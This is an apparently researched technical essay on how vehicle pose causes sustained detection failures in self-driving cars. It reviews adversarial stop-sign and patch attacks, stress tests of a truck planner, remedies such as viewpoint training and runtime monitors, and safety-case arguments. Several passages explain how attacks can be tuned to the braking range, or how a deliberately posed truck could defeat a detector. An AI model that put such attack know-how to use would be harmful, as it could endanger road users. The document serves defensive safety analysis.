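A tracker can follow a vehicle through a few missed frames, but a failure caused by pose may last much longer than that. Suppose a detector processes 20 frames a second and misses a truck in 30% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of ten in a row is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about 1 in 170,000. Ten frames last half a second, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres. If the truck should have been detected at 43 metres, the delay leads to an impact at 11 metres per second.

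Now let the chance of a miss depend on the truck's pose $\theta$, and call it $m(\theta)$. If the pose stays the same for $k$ frames, and other causes of a miss vary independently, the chance of missing all of them is the average of $m(\theta)^k$ over the poses that occur:

$$P(k \text{ misses in a row}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[\,m(\theta)^k\,] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\,[\,m(\theta)\,]\big)^k$$

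The right-hand side is the figure for independent frames, so under these assumptions any dependence on pose makes long runs of misses more likely. The next table compares three detectors that all miss 30% of frames on average.

| How misses depend on pose | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Every pose causes a miss 30% of the time | 0.0006% |
| A fifth of poses cause a miss 90% of the time, the rest 15% | 7% |
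| 30% of poses always cause a miss, the rest never | 30% |

All three detectors have a recall of 70%, so a benchmark that scores frames separately would rate them equally. The first would almost always detect the truck in time for the car to stop, while a car using the third detector would hit nearly a third of such trucks if nothing else intervened. Real detectors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A developer has to record how long misses last, as well as how often they occur, to find out where a detector lies.

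Relative motion can end the failure. If a turning car rotates at 20° a second and the detector fails only within a 2° range of yaw, the failure lasts a tenth of a second, or two frames. Approaching a stationary truck also helps if the failure comes from sparse LiDAR data, because the number of points on the truck nearly doubles as the distance falls from 60 metres to 43.

But the viewing angle changes very little during that part of the approach. For a truck 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the line of sight turns by only about 1° between 60 metres and 43 metres, the last point at which the car can stop in time. A truck that is hard to detect because of its yaw may therefore stay hard to detect until it's too late to stop. If the truck is directly ahead, its yaw relative to the line of sight does not change at all.

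A perception error can persist indefinitely when a self-driving car follows another vehicle. If both keep the same speed and direction, their relative pose stays constant, and every frame shows almost the same view. The towed pickup in Phoenix kept its odd angle for at least several minutes.

### Attacks that fool a detector but not the car

Because a brief miss is usually harmless, an attack can fool a detector without affecting how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this with altered stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed signs from three published attacks and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran four image detectors on the footage to measure detection rates over distance ranges, most of them 5 metres long. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and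 controls, and counted how often it drove past the stop line.

The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in 71% of cases, averaged over all distances. Yet none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with such signs. The detectors still found the signs often enough at medium range for the tracker to register them before the car had to brake. For example, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and under one attack the detector YOLOv3 still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

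The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. That detector, YOLOv2, never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so its misses in five of the nine distance ranges counted as successes even though the attack did not cause them. In the four nearer ranges, the average detection rate fell only from 76% to 65%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work in the critical range, which runs from the farthest distance at which the detector can find the sign down to the car's braking distance. They also weighted the sign's sizes in the image by how many frames the car would record at each one. If the car moves at a constant speed, the number of frames at image size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, because the sign grows faster in the image as the car approaches. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the sign, before and after the redesign,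 and how often the redesigned attack made the car run the sign.

| Detector | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical range | Ran the sign at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71 → 88 | 33 → 85 | 100% / – / – |
| YOLOv3 | 53 → 70 | 34 → 66 | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLOv5 | 41 → 62 | 27 → 57 | 0% / 80% / 100% |

Wang and colleagues left out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign. The overall miss rate rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but violations went from none of the runs to most of them because of when the misses occurred. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph the car could wait to brake until it was about 10 metres from the sign, and the same attack hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. A further adjustment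 raised the violation rate at that speed to 10%.

If a car needs 43 metres to stop, a pose that hides a truck only at 70 metres or only at 10 matters little, but one that hides it all the way from 70 to 43 metres could cause a crash. Each SHIFT3D search uses a single scan, so its results can't show which of these cases applies.

However, the finding that the original attacks caused no violations doesn't directly apply to pose failures, because misses in the simulation were random and independent within each distance range. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of missing any particular five in a row is about 8%. If one fixed cause accounts for all the misses, that chance can be as high as 60%. A tracker that drops an object after five missed frames would work well with the first detector but badly with the second.

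Whether an attack causes a violation also depends on the car's braking and tracker settings. One original attack never caused a violation when the car could brake at 6 m/s². With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², it caused one in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Each result comes from only ten runs, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

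### What later system-level tests found

Later studies confirm that attacks can affect a whole driving system, including end-to-end models. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several such models on recorded drives. The collision rate was 38.4% when the attacker could change the pixels of each frame separately, and 13.6% with a fixed physical patch that had to work in every frame. The patch also raised the share of dangerously short times to collision for one model, DiffusionDrive, from 4.9% to 22.8%. An attacker who has to choose one pose and leave the truck there is restricted in a similar way to one using a fixed patch, although the truck's appearance changes as the car approaches.

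Tests on recorded drives, in which nothing reacts to the car, can give misleading collision rates. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), training DiffusionDrive on one type of adversarial scene gave it the lowest collision rate of all the versions tested on recorded scenes. In closed-loop tests, however, its collision rate rose slightly, from 37.5% before the extra training to 38.8%.

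A large distance error on recorded video does not show that a car would crash. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the image of the car ahead in footage used to test openpilot, a driver-assistance system. When that car was less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack caused an average distance error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. An error that large could easily be dangerous if it lasted, but the experiment did not include braking or a driver.

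Even a closed-loop driving score may not show whether an attack causes collisions, so a safety engineer who wants to know has to count them separately. *AD²* (2026) uses a common score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, which is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60, while a car that gets stuck halfway without hitting anything scores 50.

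### A search for crashes in commercial truck software

Commercial planners can tolerate a great deal of random perception error. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a planner from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors shift the car's perceived position at every time step. The lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car, which is 1.8 metres when the car is 40 metres ahead. The sideways error has a standard deviation of a little over 0.2 metres.

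In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car. A simple driver model from traffic research, by comparison, crashed in 40% of its random runs. The researchers then tried two methods that search for harmful errors:

- **Adaptive stress testing** trains a program by trial and error to choose the position errors. The program gets a higher reward for causing a collision and for using errors that are likely under the noise model. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.
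- **Diffusion-based failure sampling** generates many sequences of errors, keeps those that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains a generative model on them. After several rounds, it produced nine collisions in 300 runs. Its error sequences were much more likely to occur under the noise model than those from stress testing.

The 94.6% figure measures how well the program learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash on the road. The random runs are a better guide to the crash rate. None of the 2,000 ended in a collision, which suggests a rate below about 0.15% for this scenario and noise model. Avoiding four of the second method's nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck could manage. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, because the truck could still have stopped in time.

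A collision required errors biased to the left. Random noise seldom produces such a bias for long. If each error is equally likely to be to the left or right, the chance of 20 in a row to the left is about one in a million. But a detector that misplaces a vehicle because of its pose could easily make the same error 20 times in a row.

This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper limit, and reason that a truck whose sensors have smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That holds for errors that vary randomly, but random testing almost never produces a constant error, such as 0.2 metres to the left in every frame, even though the error in each frame is within the normal range. A perception requirement would need to limit how long an error lasts as well as its size.

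The search varied only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle in one kind of manoeuvre. The researchers did not test cases where the truck fails to detect the vehicle at all, and they left errors in the vehicle's perceived heading and speed for future work. But the errors learned in stress testing still caused a collision in every run when the cut-in distance was 5 metres shorter or longer, so the weakness was not confined to one exact arrangement of vehicles.

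### Tests with a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tests whether offline results predict what happens on a road. The researchers collected 72 ways of corrupting camera or LiDAR data, such as simulated rain, added noise and missing points. They applied these to recordings, then applied many of them to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a public street with parked vehicles partly in its lane. Of the two driving systems tested, one steered directly from camera images, and the other used LiDAR to find obstacles and plan a path around them.

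For the LiDAR system, a large drop in detection was neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure. Two of the corruptions illustrate this:

| Corruption of LiDAR data | Detections kept on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of points | 74% on average | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Impulse noise | 96% on average | Failed at all three severities |

Across the LiDAR corruptions that could be compared, the loss of detections had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate on the road. Position error for detected objects had a correlation of only 0.19, which could be due to chance. Offline tests of the camera system predicted failures somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.56, but the five worst corruptions offline included none of the five worst on the road.

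Timing is again a likely explanation. In the successful LiDAR drives, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres on average, but vehicles still briefly disappeared and reappeared between scans. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even short gaps could cause a collision, and that repeated ones could prevent the planner from settling on a path. Their recordings contain five LiDAR scans a second, so at 20 km/h the car moved about 1.1 metres between scans. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, it would need 5.4 metres to stop. Even at this low speed, the car would cover about 40% of that distance during two missed scans.

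These results are a reason not to judge a pose failure by its effect on recall alone, but they do not measure how dangerous such failures are. The LiDAR system grouped nearby points into obstacles instead of using a trained detector, so its failures could not come from unusual headings being rare in training data. The researchers recorded only one outcome for each corruption and severity, so some of the failures could have been chance events. They did not road-test the corruptions most like a change of pose, including rotation of the LiDAR points, because these took up to 287 milliseconds per scan on the car's computer, above the limit of 200.

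## What can training and runtime checks repair?

Training on difficult views makes a network much better at recognising objects from those views, and runtime checks can catch some of the failures that remain. But most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as rotating a whole LiDAR scan or classifying pictures of single objects. Few published tests measure how well these remedies work when a single vehicle turns on the road.

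### Rotating and moving vehicles in the training data

The easiest remedy is augmentation, altering recorded data to make extra training examples. Developers of LiDAR detectors routinely rotate each scan around the sensor, often by a random angle of up to 45° either way. This trains the network on vehicles at many angles to its grid, but adds no new views of them. A scan that shows only the rear of a car still shows only the rear after rotation.

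Turning one car within a recorded scan would add new views, but the recording has no points for surfaces the sensor didn't see. With the LiDAR described earlier, a car 30 metres ahead returns about 17 points per scan line from its rear and none from its side. After a 40° turn, a real car would return about 13 points from the rear and 28 from the side, but rotating the 17 recorded points produces a car with no side. SHIFT3D solves this by inserting a complete 3D model and recalculating the laser points, although its small retraining pilot probably tested altered shapes instead of poses.

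Distance is easier to change, because a car that moves straight away from the sensor keeps the same sides in view. In *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2022) moved recorded vehicles farther away and kept only the points that a LiDAR would return from the new distance. They also removed random parts to imitate obstructed views. The method raised average precision for cars on KITTI from 85.29 to 85.72. This small gain is an average over ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how much the method helps with rare poses.

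### Training on the worst views

Adversarial training, described earlier for pixel changes, can also use difficult viewpoints. The goal is to find network weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{p_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\,[L(f_w(R_i(v)),\, y_i)]$$

Here $R_i(v)$ is a picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $p_i$ is a distribution of viewpoints. The inner step searches for the distribution that causes the most errors, and the outer step trains the network to handle it.

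ViewFool, a 2022 method, made this kind of search possible without a ready-made 3D model by learning a 3D representation of an object from photographs. It searched for one cluster of bad viewpoints per object. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues made the search fast enough for training and extended it to as many as 15 clusters per object. They used 1,000 computer-generated objects, ten in each of 100 classes, and kept one object in each class for testing. The table shows the percentage of difficult views that two image classifiers labelled correctly.

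| Training data | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Photographs and common views of the objects | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Photographs and random views | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Photographs and difficult views | 59.6 | 83.1 |

The repair changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than half a percentage point. Random views alone produced about half of the total gain for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16, although Ruan and colleagues conclude that such views are of limited use. A developer could start with random views because they require no search.

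The gains carried over to objects the networks had not trained on. According to Ruan and colleagues, the earlier pose training by Alcorn and colleagues had helped only with known objects. The better result may be partly because networks tend to fail on objects of the same class from similar viewpoints, which Ruan's team illustrates with four sofas. If this also holds for vehicles, training on many pickups should help with a new model of pickup. It might not help with a pickup hanging at an angle behind a tow truck, because the combination looks unlike either vehicle alone.

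The gains on real images were much smaller. For ResNet-50, accuracy on videos of five kinds of real objects rose by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs with unusual viewpoints and poses, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Nobody had selected these images to defeat this network, so there was less to repair. Even so, the gap between a 50-point gain on rendered images and a 1.5-point gain on photographs is a good reason to test any such repair on real vehicles.

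Later work extended the approach. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) adds a certified bound for viewpoint changes. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) trains vision-language models to represent different views of an object in the same way, and reports better resistance to viewpoint changes with no loss of original performance. Both methods deal with recognising objects, but a car also has to locate them.

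### Building rotation into the detector

Instead of teaching a network about rotation through examples, engineers can build it into the design. Suppose a detector reports a car 20 metres straight ahead, facing directly away, with a score of 0.9. Now rotate every LiDAR point 30° to the left around the sensor. A rotation-equivariant detector reports the same box rotated by 30°, about 17 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left, and the score is still 0.9. An ordinary detector might give it a lower score or the wrong size. In symbols, a detector $D$ is equivariant to a rotation $T$ if, for every point cloud $P$,

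$$D(T(P)) = T(D(P))$$

Wu and colleagues' detector, TED, approximates this by running the same network on several rotated and mirrored copies of the scan, then aligning and combining the results. With one rotation, it scored 85.73 for cars on KITTI and processed 20 scans a second. With three, it scored 87.91 but processed only 11 scans a second, and a fourth barely raised the score. TED also needed about twice as much memory as the detector it was based on.

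TED is not exactly equivariant, because it uses only a few rotations and divides space into cells. In *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the usual ways of downsampling data inside a network also break exact equivariance. They describe whether aerial image detectors need exact equivariance as an open question.

Another approach is to give the network measurements that rotation does not change, such as the distances and angles between neighbouring points. *RIDE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) added such measurements to three detectors trained on rotations of up to 45°. The table shows average precision for moderately difficult cars on KITTI.

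| Detector | Original, up to 45° | Original, any angle | With RIDE, any angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSSD | 80.3 | 58.5 | 63.2 |
| IA-SSD | 80.3 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| PointRCNN | 80.3 | 67.5 | 70.6 |

RIDE recovered between a fifth and a third of the loss. On nuScenes, the original IA-SSD lost only 4 points for cars, compared with 18 on KITTI. This is probably because nuScenes has labels for vehicles all around the ego vehicle, while KITTI has them only for the area ahead. Wider training data may therefore help more than the added measurements. The main comparison omits the obvious alternative of training the original detectors on rotations of any angle.

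### Why equivariance is incomplete

TED and RIDE deal with rotation of the whole scan, but when a truck turns, the rest of the scene does not turn with it. *Efficient Continuous Group Convolutions for Local SE(3) Equivariance in 3D Point Clouds* (2025) points out that designs for whole-scene rotation fail when only parts of a scene rotate. *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Wu and Yi, 2022) introduces EON, a network designed for this case. EON estimates which way each object faces, describes the object's shape as if it faced a standard direction, and only then adds information from the surroundings. Turning a desk should therefore not change the description of the chair next to it.

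On indoor scans, the original detector had an average precision of 28.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Scene-level equivariance lowered this to 26.9, while EON's object-level equivariance raised it to 36.5. For moderately difficult cars on KITTI, however, EON raised the score only from 78.29 to 78.61. Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain to most of those cars being aligned with the road. The benchmark contains too few turned cars for the overall score to show whether the method helps with them.

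Even a perfect object-level design can't make up for surfaces the sensor doesn't reach. Let $X$ be the whole surface of a car and $V(X)$ the part that faces the sensor. When the car turns by $T$, the sensor records $V(T(X))$, which is generally not the same as $T(V(X))$. If the sensor records only the rear of a car and the car then turns 90°, the new points come from its side, and rotating the old points can't produce them. EON's results fit this explanation, with a gain of 6.3 points on fairly complete indoor scans but 3.1 on scans from a single viewpoint, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

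Sparse data cause another problem, because a network needs enough points to work out which way an object faces. Ni and Steinbach (2026), in *REVNET*, tested networks that fill in the missing parts of partly scanned objects. When a real car had fewer than 10 LiDAR points, both equivariant networks failed to produce a reasonable shape, while an ordinary network still produced a rough car. However, the ordinary network relied on points already rotated to a standard direction using hand-drawn boxes, which a car on the road would not have. *REVNET* tested shape completion, not detection, but *Eyes All Around* also attributes most of its equivariant detector's visible failures to blocked views, sparse points and confusion between similar classes.

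### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can flag inputs that are unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs inside it that the network has not learned. Its example of the second type is a rare traffic sign with few training images. A truck on its side would be similar, because a self-driving car on a motorway ought to handle one even if the training data include very few.

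A network can fail on inputs that its training data cover, and a monitor that measures unfamiliarity may miss these failures. For example, a detector might work when a truck is at 15° and 25° but fail at 20°, even though nothing about the input at 20° is unusual.

Many monitors cannot catch objects that the detector misses. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting What Matters* that existing methods typically add a module that classifies detected objects as familiar or unfamiliar. If the detector outputs no box for a truck, the module has nothing to classify. Some methods also treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, but this would not have helped with the turned cars, because FocalsConv's confidence stayed high while its boxes were wrong.

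Rare failures also make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a failing pose occurs once in 10,000 encounters, and a monitor flags 90% of failing poses and 1% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 encounters, it will raise about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, it will risk a rear-end collision at about 100 needless stops for each failure it catches. Slowing slightly and checking again is much less disruptive, but it only helps if the alarm comes early.

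### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A self-driving car can avoid a truck without classifying it as one. In a simple version of class-free detection, software removes the laser points that lie on the road, groups the rest, and treats any group in the car's path as an obstacle. The method is a good backup for vehicles that a trained detector misses, because a sideways truck reflects laser pulses even if it does not resemble the training data. Autoware's planner already receives raw obstacle points for a similar purpose.

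The method can still miss low or distant objects that return few points, and it can mistake spray or exhaust fumes for something solid. The LiDAR system that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested on the road grouped points in this way, and the obstacles it detected still flickered when the data were corrupted. Without an obstacle's class or heading, the prediction software has little basis for predicting how it will move. The method would have shown that the Phoenix pickup was there, but not that it would keep moving at an angle.

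Taha and colleagues trained a camera and LiDAR detector to label objects as harmful or harmless instead of by type. In the training data, an object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside a zone ahead of the car. The zone turns with the steering, and its length in metres is

$$\text{length} = 2v + d_{min}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $d_{min}$ is a fixed safe distance. In simulation, the detector found types of object that were absent from its training data.

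The zone suits city speeds better than motorway speeds. At 8.35 metres per second (about 30 km/h), the higher of the two speeds in the paper's illustrations, the zone is at least 16.7 metres long. A car with the delay and braking assumed earlier needs about 10 metres to stop. At 110 km/h, the zone is 61 metres plus the fixed distance, but the car needs 93 metres to stop. The method still relies on a trained network to find objects, so an unusual pose could make the network miss a truck or place it outside the zone.

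### Comparing detections with tracks and maps

A tracker can raise an alarm when a nearby vehicle disappears even though nothing has moved in front of it. This catches a failure that begins partway through an approach, but not one present from the start. PoseGuard's comparison between cars could help in the second case, but it needs another suitably equipped car nearby.

The car can compare its laser returns with a detailed 3D map even if the detector missed a vehicle. If the map shows 80 metres of open road in one direction but laser pulses return from 35 metres, something is in the way. This check depends on accurate ego localisation, and an outdated map will cause false alarms wherever somebody has put up a new sign or barrier.

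Checks based on normal traffic can make perception worse when a vehicle is in an unusual pose. A rule that vehicles face along their lane would correct many heading errors, but it would also reject the true heading of a truck stopped sideways. It is safer to have such a rule trigger another check of the detection than overwrite the detector's output.

### Second looks where they would change the plan

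A car can't examine everything twice, so it needs a way to choose. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe a method that uses the planner to make this choice:

1. A detector processes a small, low-resolution copy of the camera image, and the planner chooses a provisional action, such as keeping its speed.
2. The software adds an imaginary vehicle at many positions on the road and records where it would change the action.
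3. The detector processes those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with any detected objects that the current action depends on.
4. If the results change the action, the software repeats the process until no new areas need checking.

On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as a full high-resolution pass in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. It helped most when the low-resolution pass had missed the object that should have made the car brake. In those frames, it agreed with the full pass 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% when the whole image was shrunk to a medium resolution, which used slightly more pixels.

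Pham and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method leads to exactly the same action as running the detector on the whole image at high resolution. One condition is that the detector gives the same results on part of an image as on the whole. The second look may therefore find a truck that the detector first missed because it was small in the image, but it will miss a truck that the detector misses at every resolution because of its heading. On nuScenes, the method found only 41% of the relevant objects that the first pass had missed, mostly because the full high-resolution pass also missed the others.

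For pose failures, a better second look would use a method that fails under different conditions, such as a class-free LiDAR check of the same areas. Limiting that check to places where an obstacle would change the vehicle's plan should also reduce false alarms. Pham and colleagues did not test this combination, but their braking results show how much the choice of areas can matter. The table compares their method with the full high-resolution pass.

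| Dataset | Braking that was necessary: method / full pass | Necessary braking that occurred: method / full pass |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 71% / 61% | 67% / 69% |
| Argoverse 2 | 77% / 71% | 78% / 82% |
| Argoverse-HD | 44% / 34% | 49% / 52% |

The method braked unnecessarily less often, but it also missed slightly more of the necessary braking. In closed-loop simulation, it caused 3.1 unnecessary hard-braking events per route, compared with 4.0 for the full pass. Both rates would be unacceptable in a robotaxi, but they are not estimates for commercial cars because the tests used a small camera-only detector trained on everyday photographs.

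### Can an attacker adapt?

An attacker who knows about a repair can search again. Retraining may make the old worst pose harmless but make a different pose dangerous. Ruan and colleagues argue that training against ViewFool alone makes a network overfit to that attack, but their results don't clearly support this. A ResNet-50 trained against ViewFool scored 55% against ViewFool and 59% against the newer search, so it did no better against the attack it had trained on. But neither search had to defeat a tracker or a class-free check, as a real attacker would.

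The main reply is that an attacker can adapt only by choosing other physically feasible poses, and the defender can search those same poses. Searching the earlier grid of 144,000 poses for 100 vehicle models in 1,000 scenes would take about 23 years on one computer at 20 frames a second, or just over a week on 1,000 computers. A developer could run that search for each major software update.

Repairs also help when they shrink a failing region without eliminating it. In the earlier parking example, the driver landed in a 2° failing band about one time in five. If retraining narrows the band to half a degree, the chance drops to about one in 20.

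This reply is strongest when an attacker can change only the vehicle's pose. Someone who adds cargo to the roof or places objects beside the truck has far more options, and no search will cover every vehicle, load and background. An attacker can also target the runtime checks. If a car stops whenever it detects something unfamiliar, anyone can make it stop by parking a truck oddly.

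## Where do pose failures weaken a safety case?

Retraining and runtime checks will leave some failing poses, so a developer has to argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Pose failures weaken that argument most where it extends test results to real roads, and where it assumes that backup systems fail independently of the detector. If someone chooses the pose on purpose, safety engineers and security engineers can also each reasonably leave the problem to the other.

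### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning connecting the two. Developers break a broad claim like "the car is acceptably safe" into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

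A newer method, Assurance 2.0, adds defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. The developer must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, want engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead of only collecting evidence that it is safe. They aim for confidence that no credible new information would overturn. That standard is hard to meet for a detector when any new search may find another failing pose.

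The table shows a small example for perception. It uses the earlier calculation that a car needs 43 metres to stop from 72 km/h.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On its approved roads, the car detects 99.9% of stopped vehicles in its lane from at least 43 metres away. |
| Evidence | The car did so in a large set of recorded drives. |
| Argument | The recordings are typical of those roads, so the car will do about as well in service. |
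| Defeater | Nearly all the recorded vehicles faced along the lane, so the result says little about a truck stopped at 40°. |

This defeater is "undercutting" because it weakens the link between the test results and the claim, without showing that the results are wrong or that the claim is false. A "rebutting" defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false.

Whether a failing pose rebuts a safety claim or only raises doubts about it depends on how the claim is worded. If the developer claims that the car always detects a stopped vehicle, one failing pose rebuts the claim. A claim of 99.9% detection allows for some misses, so one failing pose can only raise doubts about whether the figure will hold on the road. Developers usually make statistical claims, so a published failing pose will seldom prove a safety case wrong.

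An assumption in a safety case can exclude an attacker. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and written instructions. One goal in the case is that SimLingo processes camera information properly, and one stated condition of the argument is that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Someone who searches for a pose that makes perception fail, then parks a truck in it, is not behaving randomly. The assumption isn't a mistake in the paper, which mainly addresses unsafe instructions from passengers, but a developer who copied it into a case for real roads would exclude pose attacks.

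### A typical argument for perception

A developer's argument about perception might have these steps:

1. The detector meets its requirement on test data.
2. The test data represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer intends the car to drive.
3. Other sensors, later frames or the planner catch the detector's remaining errors.
4. The security process deals with malicious causes.
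5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

### Does the detector meet its requirement?

A detector can have high average recall and still miss every vehicle at some rare heading. A pose failure therefore usually leaves a premise about average recall true but makes it less useful to the safety case.

The developer can reply that no component is perfect and that brakes also have a failure rate, which is a good defence for something like a worn-out chip that fails in one car at a time. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, such events are random hardware failures and have target rates. Design errors are systematic failures, which recur whenever their cause recurs, and the remedy is to change the design or the process that produced it.

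A pose failure is much more like a design error, because it can recur in every car with the same software, as the wrong prediction did in Phoenix. A low average failure rate is therefore only partial evidence of safety.

Requiring the detector to reach a minimum score in each range of heading and distance is better than requiring only an average score across all of them. A weakness that the average would mask then becomes a failed test. However, this only helps with the variables the developer thought of, and the detector can still fail in a narrow band of poses within a range that passes overall.

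Even this is difficult for end-to-end systems without an object list, because there may be no detector output to which a requirement could apply. Japan raised a related concern at a UN meeting in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan wrote in its paper that it is hard to see how such systems make decisions and to find the cause of an accident, and proposed considering requirements specific to them.

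### Do the test data represent the operational design domain?

A developer usually defines the operational design domain by road type, speed, weather and time of day. Unless the definition also limits the headings of other vehicles, a truck stopped at 40° to the lane falls within the domain. A test set could match the domain on all of these conditions and still contain almost no vehicles at an angle to the lane.

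A similar gap came up in drafting guidance for the new UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed correcting a passage on safety cases because an operational design domain does not define traffic behaviour.

Better sampling can fix this for ordinary traffic, but not for an attacker. Let $r$ be the chance that an ordinary encounter with another vehicle ends in a crash because of a perception error, and $r^*$ the chance when an attacker has chosen the pose. If attackers arrange a share $\alpha$ of all encounters, the overall risk is

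$$R = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,r^*$$

A perfect random sample of traffic would measure $r$ but provide no information about the second term. Suppose $r$ is 1 in 100 million and $r^*$ is one half. A fleet with a million encounters a day would have one ordinary crash of this kind every 100 days on average. One staged encounter every 50 days would add another crash every 100 days on average, doubling the rate.

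The developer's strongest reply is that $\alpha$ seems to be zero so far, since no public account of a real crash suggests a pose attack. The test data can support a claim about traffic, and the safety case can openly assume that nobody is choosing poses. That is enough for most purposes. But $\alpha$ could rise suddenly, for example after someone publishes a pose that works, and years of safe driving before that day would not lower the risk after it. The developer can't control $\alpha$ but can lower $r^*$ by searching for failing poses and repairing them. The repairs also help when traffic produces the same poses by chance.

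### Do the backups catch what is left?

This step often depends on multiplying failure rates. If the detector misses 1 vehicle in 1,000 and an independent backup also misses 1 in 1,000, both miss the same vehicle about 1 time in 1,000,000. But if a tenth of each system's misses come from a cause that makes both fail together, both miss about 1 vehicle in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

An awkward vehicle pose can make several sensors fail together, and keep failing from frame to frame, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. The developer therefore needs to show that the backups work at the poses where the detector fails, not just on average.

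The developer can reasonably reply that many detector failures never affect how a car drives, as the stop-sign experiments showed. The developer can also add a backup that fails for different reasons, such as a check that detects obstacles without classifying them. Testing the whole system on the worst poses found by a search would then show whether the car avoids the truck.

Pai, whose work Chen and colleagues review, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and that assuring a machine-learning model alone is not enough. By the same reasoning, making only the detector fail in a test doesn't show that the car is unsafe.

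The backups are less convincing when the detector finds a vehicle but gets its heading wrong, or when the software wrongly predicts its movement. The companies reported wrong predictions after the crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco and Las Vegas.

### Who deals with malicious causes?

ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Security engineers who follow it list what needs protecting, such as software, cryptographic keys and sensor data, and work out how an attacker could damage these assets. They rate each threat by its impact and how feasible the attack is.

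If someone deliberately parks a truck at an angle, the security team has no message to authenticate and no intruder to shut out. It could reasonably treat the problem as a perception weakness and leave it to the safety team. But the safety team might already have excluded deliberate acts because the security team deals with attackers. Both teams could then overlook the truck even if their work is thorough.

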